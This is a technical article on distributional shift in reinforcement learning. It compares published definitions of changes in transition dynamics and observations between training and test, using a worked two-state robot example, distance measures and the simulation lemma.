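# Distributional shift in reinforcement learning: defining changes in transition dynamics and observations between training and test

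## Markov decision processes, partial observability and the idea of distributional shift

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. An agent often learns in one environment, such as a simulator, and works in another, such as a factory floor. Distributional shift is a difference between the two environments that changes the probabilities of what the agent encounters. A rule for acting that earned high rewards in training can then earn low ones or cause damage, and the agent may have no way of detecting the change.

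The environment may respond to actions differently at test time than in training. For example, a real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, so the same motor command moves a robot to a different place. The robot's observations may also change while the environment stays the same, as when its camera lens is dirty. Researchers have proposed several definitions to capture one or both kinds of change, but none has become standard. Most of these definitions start from the same model of an agent in its environment, described below.

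### The environment and the agent

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes (MDPs). *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small test environments from DeepMind, describes each environment by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. At each time step, the agent observes the current state s and takes an action a. The environment moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′|s,a), and the agent receives a reward. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

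Few real agents observe the state directly. A robot with a camera, for example, receives pixels and has to work out its position from them. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) therefore adds a set of possible observations and a probability O(o|s) of each observation o in each state s. RL papers commonly cite *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) for this model. That paper applied methods from operations research to choosing actions when the state is hidden. Some versions differ slightly. *CROP* (Altmann, Ritz and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for simplifying what an agent observes, lets the observation depend on the last action as well as the state. This would cover a camera that blurs when the robot moves. The simpler O(o|s) is enough for most of what follows.

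*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) writes the POMDP as three functions, each with its own source of randomness. One produces the next state from the old state and the action, another produces what the agent perceives from the current state, and the last produces the action from the agent's history. In this formulation, the first two functions describe the environment, and either can change without the other.

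The running example is a robot that stands on the left or right side of a room and has a slightly unreliable camera.

| Part of the model | In the two-sided room |
|---|---|
| States | Left, right |
| Actions | Stay, switch |
| Transition probabilities T | "Stay" keeps the robot's side with certainty; "switch" changes it with probability 0.9 |
| Observation probabilities O | The camera shows the true side with probability 0.9 |
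| Reward | 1 for each step that ends on the left, otherwise 0 |

The robot receives the reward during training but does not see it at test time.

A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to pick actions from what it has observed. In an MDP it can be a function of the state, but in a POMDP it may have to depend on the whole history of observations and actions, since one observation may not be enough to identify the state. The robot's trained policy uses only the latest camera reading, staying when the camera shows left and switching when it shows right.

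The agent is trained to achieve a high expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over time. This sum is usually discounted, so a reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

The visitation distribution gives how often each state, or each state-action pair, occurs when a given policy runs in a given environment. The robot leaves the left side only if the camera errs and the switch succeeds, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 per step. It returns from the right if the camera is correct and the switch succeeds, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Departures and returns must balance in the long run, so the robot spends 90% of its time on the left (0.9 × 0.09 = 0.1 × 0.81) and earns an average reward of 0.9 per step. The state-action shares are 81% left-and-stay, 9% left-and-switch, 9% right-and-switch and 1% right-and-stay.

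### The probability of a trajectory

A trajectory τ is the full record of a run: states, observations and actions in order. Let μ be the starting distribution and let hₜ stand for everything the agent has observed and done up to its choice at time t. The probability of a trajectory of n steps is

P(τ) = μ(s₀) × ∏ₜ O(oₜ|sₜ) × π(aₜ|hₜ) × T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ), with t running from 0 to n − 1.

Suppose the robot starts on each side with probability 0.5. In one short run, it starts on the right (0.5), the camera shows right (0.9), the policy picks "switch" (1), the robot reaches the left (0.9), the camera shows left (0.9), the policy picks "stay" (1) and the robot remains there (1). The probability of this run is the product of these numbers, about 0.36.

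A test environment can alter μ, O and T, but the agent's policy stays the same if it is frozen after training. The policy terms then cancel when we divide a trajectory's probability at test by its probability in training, leaving only ratios of starting, observation and transition probabilities. If "switch" worked with probability 0.6 at test, the run above would be two-thirds as likely as in training, because it contains one switch. If the camera's accuracy fell to 0.6 instead, the run would be four-ninths as likely, because it contains two readings. Someone who could see the states would find the altered term by counting, but the robot can't do this because it records only readings and actions.

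In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) factorise a single step in nearly the same way but add a term for the reward, which can also change in a test environment. They also point out that the starting distribution determines only the first state of an episode. Every later state is drawn from T, so if an agent encounters unfamiliar states halfway through a run, that is not evidence that the starting distribution has changed.

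### Keeping track of a hidden state

An agent that knows T and O can do better than react to the latest reading. It can maintain a belief b, a probability distribution over the hidden states given its past actions and observations, and update the belief in two steps after each action a and new observation o:

- Predict with T: b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′|s,a) b(s)
- Correct with O: b′(s′) = O(o|s′) b̄(s′) / Σₓ O(o|x) b̄(x), where x runs over all states

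The robot is equally likely to start on either side. The camera shows right, and correction lowers the probability of left from 0.5 to 0.1. The robot then tries to switch sides, so prediction raises the probability of left to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. The camera now shows left, and correction raises it to 0.738/0.756, or about 0.98.

Suppose the robot then stays and the camera shows right. The trained policy would switch. The belief still assigns probability 0.82 to left, so staying is much better. The robot ends on the left with probability 0.82 if it stays and 0.24 if it switches. The trained policy is therefore not the best one for this room, though training could plausibly produce it in an agent without memory.

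The advantage of using a belief depends on the accuracy of T and O. If either changes after training and the agent keeps using its training values, its beliefs will be wrong even if it computes them correctly. The denominator in the correction step is the probability that the agent's model gave to the observation before it arrived, so a long run of low values would be a reason to distrust the model. This probability depends on both T and O, however, so a low value alone does not show which of them is wrong.

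### Distributional shift in supervised learning

The term "distributional shift" came to RL from supervised learning, where a system learns to predict a label y from an input x. It means that the joint distribution of x and y differs between training and test, so P_train(x,y) ≠ P_test(x,y). Since P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x), the change can be in the input distribution P(x), in the conditional distribution P(y|x), or in both.

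In covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) changes between training and test, while the relation between input and label, P(y|x), stays the same. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings and then used on noisy ones is roughly such a case. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different correct label or different label probabilities. This happens in mail filtering when users start to regard messages they once welcomed as junk. Both kinds of shift can happen together.

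The distinction matters in practice because covariate shift has a remedy, at least in theory. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes weighting each training example by P_test(x)/P_train(x), then using the weighted examples to estimate performance under the test distribution or to retrain the model. The variance of these estimates becomes very large, or infinite, unless the two distributions are close. The paper's more serious objection is that the method assumes P(y|x) is the same in training and test, which cannot be checked without labels. Labelled data is plentiful in training, but there is little or none at test, so a system that relies on this assumption may fail silently.

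Amodei and colleagues mention other possible assumptions, for instance that P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays constant. The mix of cases is then new, but each kind of case still produces the same inputs. This is closer to the position of a robot with a camera.

### Why the definition does not carry over

Supervised learning theory normally assumes that examples are independent draws from one distribution. Altmann and colleagues note that good performance at one stage would then imply similar performance at the others. The steps of an RL run are not independent even when nothing has shifted. The robot's next state is left with probability 0.91 after a step on the left and 0.81 after a step on the right. In the extreme case of a robot that always chose "stay", a thousand steps of data would contain one draw from the starting distribution and 999 repetitions of it. This dependence also makes errors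 persist. A robot that wrongly switches has to continue from the wrong side, whereas mislabelling one photograph does not affect which photograph a classifier receives next.

Reinforcement learning also provides no labels. The agent receives a reward only for the action it took, so it doesn't learn what another action would have earned, and the robot receives no reward at all at test time. One has to choose what counts as x and y, and the choice affects how a shift is classified. If x is a state and action and y is the next state, then P(y|x) is T, and a change in the transition probabilities is a concept shift. If x is the camera reading and y is the side of the room, neither P(x) nor P(y|x) corresponds to a single part of the environment.

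The problem in that last case arises because the policy helps to produce the agent's own inputs. Suppose we keep the room and the camera the same but replace the trained policy with one that always switches. The robot now spends half its time on each side. The share of "left" readings falls from 82% to 50%, so P(x) has changed. The probability that the robot is on the left when the camera shows left also falls, from about 0.99 to 0.9, because a larger share of "left" readings now come from a robot on the right. P(y|x) has therefore changed too. By the supervised definitions this is both covariate shift and concept shift, even though none of the environment's probabilities have changed. P(x|y), the camera's accuracy on each side, has stayed constant, and it is the same quantity as O.

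Learning continually changes the policy, so if a shift were defined by comparing observed data alone, almost every update would count as one. Wibowo and colleagues' definition excludes such cases. In offline RL, however, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, researchers use "distributional shift" for this kind of mismatch between the situations in the data and those the learned policy would visit. This problem can arise even when the environment has not changed, and a remedy for it may not help when the environment does change, such as when a floor becomes slippery.

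### How the term entered AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016) listed robustness to distributional shift among five research problems about accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed AI systems. Its running example was a fictional cleaning robot. Strategies the robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor, and if it had never seen a pet, it might try to wash an office pet with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system facing a new distribution to perform well often, and to know when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. They wrote that the problem becomes more complex in RL, and observed that an agent can act to clarify a doubtful input, such as by moving closer to a speaker it cannot hear. However, their formal discussion was about prediction, with one distribution for training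 and another for testing.

Leike and colleagues moved the problem into MDPs in November 2017. They asked how to ensure that an agent "behaves robustly when its test environment differs from the training environment", and gave the move from simulator to real world as the standard example. They classed this as a robustness problem, meaning that the agent sees the reward its designers want it to maximise but can still fail. Their test was a "lava world", a grid in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The safe crossing is one cell higher or lower at test than in training. The agent trains on a single map. They argued that if it had trained on many, the test map would have been another draw from a familiar distribution.

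*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on blocking unsafe actions, still poses their question in the same words. But the question doesn't specify which probabilities differ between the environments, which makes the lava world harder to classify than it seems. The agents of Leike and colleagues receive the entire grid as input. If the map is part of the state, moving the lava changes only the starting state, not the rule that lava is fatal. The 2025 paper's agent observes only its own coordinates. For such an agent, moving a hazard would leave the observed cell the same but change what a move from it leads to, so T would differ between the environments. Altmann and colleagues, whose test grids follow the same design, instead write the shift as a second set of states that the agent may meet in place of the first.

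## Defining a shift by which probabilities changed

Several research groups have tried to settle cases like the lava world by comparing the training and test environments one part at a time and naming the part that differs. In the two-sided room, for example, T has changed if "switch" starts to fail more often, and O has changed if the camera starts to err more often. The published definitions differ on which parts to compare and which changes should count, and they are inconsistent with each other even on ordinary cases such as a repainted wall.

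### Hazards sorted by the elements of an MDP

In *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues started from the concern that a trained RL system returns an action in any situation, even one unlike anything in its training. Many terms for the problem already existed, including domain adaptation, robustness and out-of-distribution detection. According to the paper's abstract, these approaches struggle to provide clear boundaries when applied to safety-critical problems.

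The group instead proposed tracing each hazard to the elements of the MDP: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the rewards and the starting distribution. For an automated vehicle that has to reach a destination in a warehouse without collisions, they listed hazards absent from its training, such as workers in its way, a changed layout, an unusual starting position, a malfunction of the vehicle and noisy sensors. They assigned each hazard to one or two elements so that engineers could isolate a problem and treat it separately. They left detecting such changes as another task.

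The scheme has no entry for observation probabilities because the agent in an MDP sees the state directly. Noisy sensors therefore had to go under one of the five elements, although none of them describes what a sensor does. The scheme also includes the sets of states and actions, which are not probabilities, and this makes some shifts ambiguous. A worker who never appeared in training might count as a change in the set of states or in how the environment responds, and the scheme has no rule for choosing between them.

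### Counting only changes to the transition probabilities

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) built a narrower definition on the same decomposition to specify when an alarm should go off. In image classification, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of the classes the system has learned. An RL agent has no such classes, and several policies may be equally good in the same situation.

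Their replacement definition counts data from the training MDP, M, as in-distribution and data from Γ(M) as OOD, where Γ is a "semantic perturbation" that turns M into another MDP. Haider and colleagues argue that a semantic perturbation should effectively shift the transition function, either by bringing new concepts into the environment or by changing its dynamics. They treat sensor noise as making the environment partially observable without changing its dynamics. Under this definition, a robot would be in an OOD environment if its "switch" now worked with probability 0.6, but not if its camera were now right with probability 0.6.

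The wording is not entirely consistent. Γ may act on "any aspect of an MDP", but the explanation of "semantic" requires the transition function to change. Under a literal reading, making a robot always start on the right, or earn its reward there, would perturb the MDP, but not semantically.

The 2023 paper also covers how strong a perturbation must be, but only at the two extremes. If the perturbation is minor, so that Γ(M) ≈ M, the policy is expected to perform as before and the detector to raise no alarm. If it is severe, the policy is expected to perform worse and the detector to raise an alarm. The paper acknowledges that this may oversimplify some cases.

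The two-sided room is one such case. When "switch" works with probability 0.6, the robot leaves the left side with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 per step and returns with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. It still spends 90% of its time on the left and earns 0.9 per step in the long run. When the camera's accuracy falls to 0.6 instead, the robot leaves with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and returns with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so it spends only 60% of its time on the left. The camera change, which the definition excludes, reduces the long-run reward by a third, while the change to "switch", which it includes, has no effect on that reward. This result depends partly on the symmetry of the small example, and many changes in dynamics do reduce reward. But a definition based only on T will not reliably identify the changes that affect how well the policy performs.

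### Sensory and semantic anomalies

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, kept the line between the two kinds of change but gave both of them a name. They adapted their terms from a survey of supervised learning by Yang and colleagues:

- A sensory anomaly changes the observations that the agent receives and leaves the environment's dynamics unchanged. If the agent can no longer see the full state as a result, the MDP has become a POMDP.
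- A semantic anomaly changes the transition function by changing the dynamics.
- Generalised OOD detection is the task of identifying an anomaly of either kind.

Two of their test environments illustrate the distinction between sensory and semantic anomalies. Both generate a sequence of random noise at the start of each episode. The first computes the next state normally and then adds noise to what the agent sees. The second adds noise to the current state before computing the next one, so the disturbance carries forward into later states. The anomaly is sensory in the first environment and semantic in the second, although the same kind of process generates the noise in both.

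Nasvytis and colleagues also wrote that some recent papers had been inaccurate about the changes their anomalies make to the MDP, but the objections in the appendix they cite for this concern terminology. The appendix identifies no paper that altered one part of an environment while claiming to have altered another. One objection is that the 2023 definition by Haider's group leaves no useful term for sensor anomalies, which many earlier papers had studied. Another is that nobody outside RL uses the terms "sensor-injected" and "dynamics-injected" anomalies, which Danesh and Fern introduced in 2021, though Nasvytis and colleagues accept the distinction itself.

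A better candidate for a misdescribed shift is in Danesh and Fern's work. Haider and colleagues (2023) observe that Danesh and Fern coined the term "out-of-distribution dynamics detection" but constructed their OOD cases solely by adding noise to observations. If that is right, their tests changed O, although the term refers to a change in T.

### Whether sensor noise should count

One argument for leaving out sensor noise is that, according to Haider and colleagues, its detection is already well understood, and classical methods apply directly to most RL systems. They consider the problem of recognising that the environment itself has changed largely unexplored, and they object that most work described as OOD detection for RL covers sensor noise, limited test scenarios or narrow problem definitions. Another argument is that if only the camera has deteriorated, everything the agent has learned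 about the effects of its actions is still true.

Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has trained in normal weather and meets a hailstorm. The ice disturbs the camera images and makes the road slippery, so a single event changes both O and T. They want a common vocabulary for the two effects and think a good detector should ideally notice both.

The argument for including sensor noise in the definition seems stronger. Existing methods handle sensor noise well, which is a reason to aim a new detector at something else, but this doesn't show that the test environment is the same as the training one. The robot with the worse camera has lost a third of its reward, and its designers would want to know. Haider and colleagues themselves tested their detector on existing benchmarks with sensor noise as well as on their own semantic scenarios.

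In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) compared several OOD detectors and warned that standard evaluation schemes can lead to misleading conclusions, depending on which definition of "unknown" the evaluator applies. They also found it hard in practice to separate harmless OOD events from potentially unsafe ones.

### The joint distribution of a single step

Wibowo and colleagues go further than either side of this dispute and compare everything that happens in one step of interaction. Their variables are the state s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r. By the chain rule of probability, any joint distribution of these five can be written as

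p(s,o,a,s′,r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s,o) p(s′|s,o,a) p(r|s,o,a,s′)

Two assumptions about the environment simplify the right-hand side. Once the state and action are known, the observation tells us nothing more about the next state, because the world responds to what the agent does and not to what it sees. The observation likewise adds nothing about the reward once the state, action and next state are known. This leaves

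p(s,o,a,s′,r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s,o) p(s′|s,a) p(r|s,a,s′)

A separate "generating function" produces each factor, and these functions define the taxonomy's five components. The state factor is a component only at the start of an episode, because T governs every later state.

| Component | A change of this kind in the two-sided room |
|---|---|
| Starting distribution | The robot begins every episode on the right |
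| Observation mechanism | The camera's accuracy falls to 0.6 |
| Policy implementation | A cheaper chip rounds the policy's numbers, so the robot sometimes stays when the camera shows right |
| Transition dynamics | "Switch" works with probability 0.6 |
| Reward mechanism | The robot earns its reward on the right instead of the left |

Policy implementation is an unusual item on such a list because the environment may be the same as in training. It covers changes in how a machine runs a policy, such as lower numerical precision or the removal of parts of a network, when these alter the policy's action probabilities.

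Under this definition, a distributional shift is a difference between the joint distributions before and after, for given policy parameters. On its first step, the robot has an even chance of starting on either side. The probability that it starts on the left, sees left, stays, ends on the left and earns 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.45. With the worse camera, this falls to 0.3. With the worse switch, it remains 0.45, but the probability that the robot starts on the right, sees right, switches, reaches the left and earns 1 falls from 0.405 to 0.27. Each change alters the joint distribution, so each is a shift.

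The joint distributions can differ only if at least one generating function differs. This condition excludes a change of policy alone. In a June 2026 version, Wibowo and colleagues had defined shift differently, with a separate class of "internal" shifts driven by the agent.

Conversely, a change in a generating function alters the joint distribution as long as it affects situations that actually occur. Changes in two functions cannot cancel out in the joint distribution, because each function governs a different factor of it, but they can cancel out in the observations alone, for instance when a mirrored camera hides a change in the starting side.

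The proviso makes the definition depend on the policy. Suppose a robot always stays where it is and someone jams its switching mechanism. T has changed, but the robot never uses the part that changed, so the joint distribution is the same and there is no shift under the inequality. An engineer who wants to know whether a brake still works before anyone needs it would do better to compare the generating functions directly.

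Memory complicates the action factor too. A robot that keeps a belief may stay or switch after the same reading on the same side, depending on its earlier readings. A worse camera changes those earlier readings, so it also changes how often each action follows a given side and reading, even if the policy and the chip stay the same. Wibowo and colleagues treat memory as internal to the policy, so on their scheme only the observation mechanism has changed, although the observed frequencies for the action factor would differ too.

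### When the change happens and what follows from it

Wibowo and colleagues describe the timing of a change, which they call the interaction regime, separately from the component that changes. In the OOD regime, the component differs between training and evaluation. In the non-stationary regime, it changes at some moment during continuing interaction. A combined regime has both kinds of change. For example, the transition dynamics change in the OOD regime if the factory floor is more slippery than the simulated one, and in the non-stationary regime if the floor becomes wet one afternoon while the robot is still learning. A full description of a shift includes both the regime and the changed component or components.

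This correction is useful because researchers often use "OOD" and "non-stationary" as if they were kinds of change. Separating the regimes still requires a convention. For example, some agents adapt to a new environment through their memory while their trained parameters stay frozen. Wibowo and colleagues place these cases in the OOD regime if the environment changed between training and evaluation.

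Defining a shift by which probabilities changed also separates its source from its effects, such as changes in trajectories, visitation distributions and returns. If a slippery floor sends a robot into corners it never visited in training, the source is the change in transition dynamics, and the visits to those corners are an effect.

This separation works well for an experimenter who made the change and knows what it was, but it is little help to someone who only sees a robot's success rate fall. Wibowo and colleagues accept that their taxonomy cannot determine the source in that situation, and they leave the problem open. They add that a fall in performance does not establish that a shift has occurred.

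Their "source" closely resembles an intervention in causal modelling, which is a deliberate change to one mechanism of a model. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) defines a distribution shift as any change in the probability distribution of a random variable. That definition would include every downstream effect, but the paper models shifts as interventions and focuses on the state variables. *AdaRL* (2021) represents shifts in more detail. It describes each environment by transition, observation and reward functions and uses "change factors" to record what differs between environments. Binary masks mark which factors affect which dimensions of the state. A mask could show, for example, that a change in friction alters an object's speed but not its colour.

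Some causal work distinguishes a changed objective, such as a new reward, from a changed environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) calls these task shifts and domain shifts, respectively, and restricts its main results to domain shifts. It also includes the removal of some of a policy's inputs, which Haider's group would presumably have called partial observability. The two-sided room shows why one might keep the objective separate. If the reward moved to the right side, the robot would earn 0.1 per step instead of 0.9, but its readings and actions would stay the same because it receives no reward signal at test time.

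### Noise added to an action

Suppose the robot's motor carries out the opposite of one command in ten. Whether T has changed depends on what "action" means. T is unchanged if a is what the motor actually does. But if a is the command, T has changed, because a robot on the left that commands "stay" now ends up on the right with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, where the probability used to be zero.

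Wibowo and colleagues classified experiments from Robust Gymnasium, a benchmark that adds noise to the output of a trained policy. They treated a as the action before the noise, so they counted the noise as a transition change. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they describe a as the executed action and list hardware execution among the conditions of policy implementation. Under that definition, the noise would be a policy-implementation shift.

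*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust RL methods, avoids the ambiguity by using separate variables for the command and the executed action. It defines the dynamics on the executed action and classifies changes between command and execution separately, as action shift. By contrast, the benchmark that Haider's group built for changes in dynamics includes action noise along with changes in body mass and external forces.

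These descriptions of the motor never give conflicting predictions. If A(ã|s,a) is the probability that command a in state s results in executed action ã, then the probability that the command leads to state s′ is the sum over ã of A(ã|s,a) × T(s′|s,ã). Someone with only a log of commands and resulting states can estimate this sum but not A and T separately. Adding a sensor on the motor makes it possible to estimate both, and so to tell whether to repair the motor or the floor.

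### Walls, lights and cameras

There is more disagreement about how to classify changes in appearance. When Wibowo and colleagues applied their taxonomy to RL-ViGen, a benchmark that tests trained policies under visual changes, they chose to define the state as the whole scene, including its colours and layout. Under this convention, repainting a wall changes the starting distribution, because the wall has its new colour when the episode begins and keeps it. A light that moves during the episode is a transition change, because it changes the state from one step to the next. The camera's position, angle and field of view determine how the scene becomes an image, so changing any of these changes the observation mechanism.

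Chen and colleagues classify changes of camera, lighting, colour and blur as "semantic shift" and say that these changes act primarily through the observation function. Their category therefore includes much of what Nasvytis and colleagues would call sensory.

| Change at test | Wibowo and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the policy's action | Transition dynamics | Separate "action shift" |
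| Repainted wall | Starting distribution | Mainly the observation function |
| Moving light | Transition dynamics | Mainly the observation function |
| Moved camera | Observation mechanism | Mainly the observation function |
| Relocated goal | Starting distribution | Possibly transitions and rewards too |

Under the convention of Wibowo and colleagues, the lava world counts as a change in the starting distribution, because the state includes the map whether or not the agent can see it. They classify the relocated holes and rearranged mazes of Altmann and colleagues the same way.

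This convention also produces some odd groupings. In a driving simulator, new weather, new lighting and a move from motorways to roads with roundabouts and tunnels all count as changes in the starting distribution. A robot trained with one arm and tested with another has two changed components, because the new arm moves differently and looks different. Wibowo and colleagues classified eleven published studies in this way and found none that tested a change in the observation mechanism. They warn that the selection was illustrative and that such studies may well exist elsewhere. The convention partly explains the result, because one of the eleven studies changed background colours, which many readers would call a change in what the agent sees.

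### How the choice of state decides the verdict

The wall and the camera differ less than they appear to in the table. The wall's colour and the camera's angle are both set before the episode begins and stay the same throughout it. If the angle were a state variable, moving the camera would change the starting distribution, just as repainting the wall does. Including the angle in the state would be natural for a camera mounted on a moving arm.

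Even the worse camera in the two-sided room can be rewritten this way. The new model adds a variable to the state that records whether the camera is working or faulty. The camera shows the true side when it is working and the wrong side when it is faulty. At each step it works with probability 0.9, regardless of what happened before. The robot receives readings with the same probabilities as in the original model, but O is now deterministic. If the camera's accuracy falls to 0.6, O stays the same and the probability that the next state contains a working camera changes. That probability belongs to T, except for the first reading, where it belongs to the starting distribution. The physical event and its consequences are the same as before, but the change is now in the transitions instead of the observations.

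A smaller state can have the same effect. Suppose an engineer treats the camera reading as the state, as people often do when they model a robot as an MDP. Under the trained policy, a "left" reading followed by "stay" leads to another "left" reading with probability of about 0.89, but with the worse camera the probability is about 0.54. The transition probabilities in the engineer's model have changed a lot, although each action still affects the robot's true side as before. A definition that counts only changes to the transition function would exclude this change if the state is the robot's true side, and include it if the state is the reading.

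Some changes can be assigned to a single component only if the state includes enough variables. Nasvytis and colleagues were interested in dust or a smudge on a lens, which causes a series of related errors instead of scattered ones. Suppose the room's camera still errs on one reading in ten overall, but its errors now come in runs of about ten. O(o|s) gives the probability of a single reading, so it cannot represent the runs. The extra variable for a faulty camera can represent them, because a faulty camera would tend to remain faulty at the next step. The smudge is then a transition change in the enlarged model, although it remains a sensory anomaly by the definition of Nasvytis and colleagues.

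Delays raise the same problem. If the camera shows where the robot was one step ago, the reading depends on the previous state rather than the current one. If the motor is slow, the next state depends on an earlier command. Chen and colleagues say that no single component of the MDP represents latency cleanly, and they list it as a separate source of shift. One could instead include the previous side, or the commands still waiting to take effect, in the state. The delayed reading would then depend only on the current state, so the camera delay would count as an observation change. The slow motor would count as a transition change.

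## What changed transitions and changed observations do to a policy

Once an engineer has decided what counts as the state, T and O are well defined. One can then measure how much each changes between training and test, and calculate how much return the policy loses as a result. The size of a shift is a poor guide to the size of that loss. A frozen policy may also fail under a change that a better-informed agent could handle without losing any return.

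### Distances between environments

Researchers measure a shift by comparing the distributions that T and O give in training with those they give at test. Most of the results below use total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions. If "switch" works with probability 0.9 in training and 0.6 at test, the probabilities of success and failure each change by 0.3, so the distance is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), a paper on trimming the networks that represent policies, uses an equivalent definition: the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. At a distance of 0.3, the probability of any event, such as a collision on the next step, has therefore risen by at most 0.3. But total variation ignores how far apart the outcomes are. A robot that always stops past its old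 stopping point is at distance 1 from training whether it overshoots by a centimetre or by ten metres, because the old and new positions never coincide.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities by their ratio. For a test distribution P and a training distribution Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

For the weaker switch, this is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. Exchanging P and Q gives about 0.23, so the order matters. The divergence is infinite if the test environment produces an outcome that had probability zero in training. Suppose "stay", which never failed in training, now fails once in a thousand attempts. The total variation distance is only 0.001, but the KL divergence is infinite. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, use divergences to build sets of possible test environments. They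 exclude this case by requiring that any outcome with probability zero in training also have probability zero at test. That is a strong restriction for safety work, where the main concern is often an outcome that was absent from training.

KL is still useful because it is often easier to calculate than total variation, and the square root of half the KL divergence is an upper bound on total variation. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) uses the inequality for this reason. For the weaker switch, the bound is 0.39 and the true total variation is 0.3.

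The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For the two overshooting robots, it is one centimetre and ten metres. However, it depends on how we choose to measure the distance between outcomes, and a natural choice can mislead. A centimetre matters far more at the top of a staircase than in the middle of a floor. Similarly, a neural network may choose different actions for two images that differ only slightly in every pixel.

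Control theorists face the same choice when they ask whether a controller designed for a slightly wrong model will work on the real system. As the robot's overshoot shrinks from a centimetre to a millimetre and on towards zero, the models approach the truth in the sense called weak convergence, but their total variation distance from it stays at 1. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control*, derived guarantees that can apply even when models converge only weakly, along with some negative results. According to *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024), a survey, an error in the starting distribution becomes harmless as it vanishes in total variation. If it vanishes only weakly, the sensor's reading probabilities must also vary continuously with the state, as measured by total variation.

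### The largest gap and the average gap

An environment has many states and actions, so these distances still have to be combined into one number. One option is to take the largest distance over all states and actions. Another is to average the distances over the policy's visitation distribution.

The robot's trained policy chooses "stay" on 82% of steps and "switch" on 18%. If the transition probabilities for "switch" change by 0.3, the average gap is 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.054. If those for "stay" change by 0.3, it is 0.246. If the camera's accuracy changes by 0.3 on both sides of the room, the change affects every step, so the average gap is 0.3. The largest gap is 0.3 in all three cases.

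*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) bounds the change in a policy's value with the average gap, which is never larger than the largest gap and is often much smaller. An engineer can also estimate the average gap from situations the policy encounters. But the size of the shift then depends on the policy, so anyone who retrains the policy has to measure it again. The largest gap covers every policy, but a single situation that no robot ever encounters can determine it.

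### A bound for changed transitions

Let V(s) be a policy's expected discounted return from state s in the training environment, called its value, and let V′(s) be its value in the test environment. Suppose the policy has no memory, the reward depends on the current state and action, and every reward lies between 0 and Rmax, so that all values lie between 0 and Rmax/(1−γ). Suppose also that only T has changed, to T′, and that the largest total variation distance between them is ε.

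The expected reward on the current step is the same in both environments, so it cancels:

V(s) − V′(s) = γ Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ [T(s′|s,a) − T′(s′|s,a)] V(s′) + γ Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ T′(s′|s,a) [V(s′) − V′(s′)]

The first sum is the cost of one changed step. At worst, the change moves probability ε from the best next state to the worst, and their values differ by at most Rmax/(1−γ), so this sum is at most γεRmax/(1−γ). The remaining sum is the same difference in value one step later, multiplied by γ. Repeating the argument adds a one-step cost at every later step, discounted by 1, γ, γ² and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which gives

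|V(s) − V′(s)| ≤ γεRmax/(1−γ)²

With γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.01, the value can change by at most 0.9, out of a maximum of 10. A one per cent change in the dynamics could therefore reduce the return by up to nine per cent of its maximum. In the two-sided room, the reward depends on where the step ends, so the change can also affect the immediate reward, and the factor γ in the numerator disappears.

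This result is called the simulation lemma, and Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to study exploration. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves it the same way, as a discounted sum of one-step errors. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) also gives a version that uses the distance between the distributions of whole trajectories.

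The bound is loose when the shift is large or the horizon is long. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets the test environment misplace a fresh share ε of the probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. After t steps, the overlap is at least (1−ε)ᵗ, and only the rest can lose reward. When the rewards themselves have not changed, this gives

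|V(s) − V′(s)| ≤ Rmax × [1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε))]

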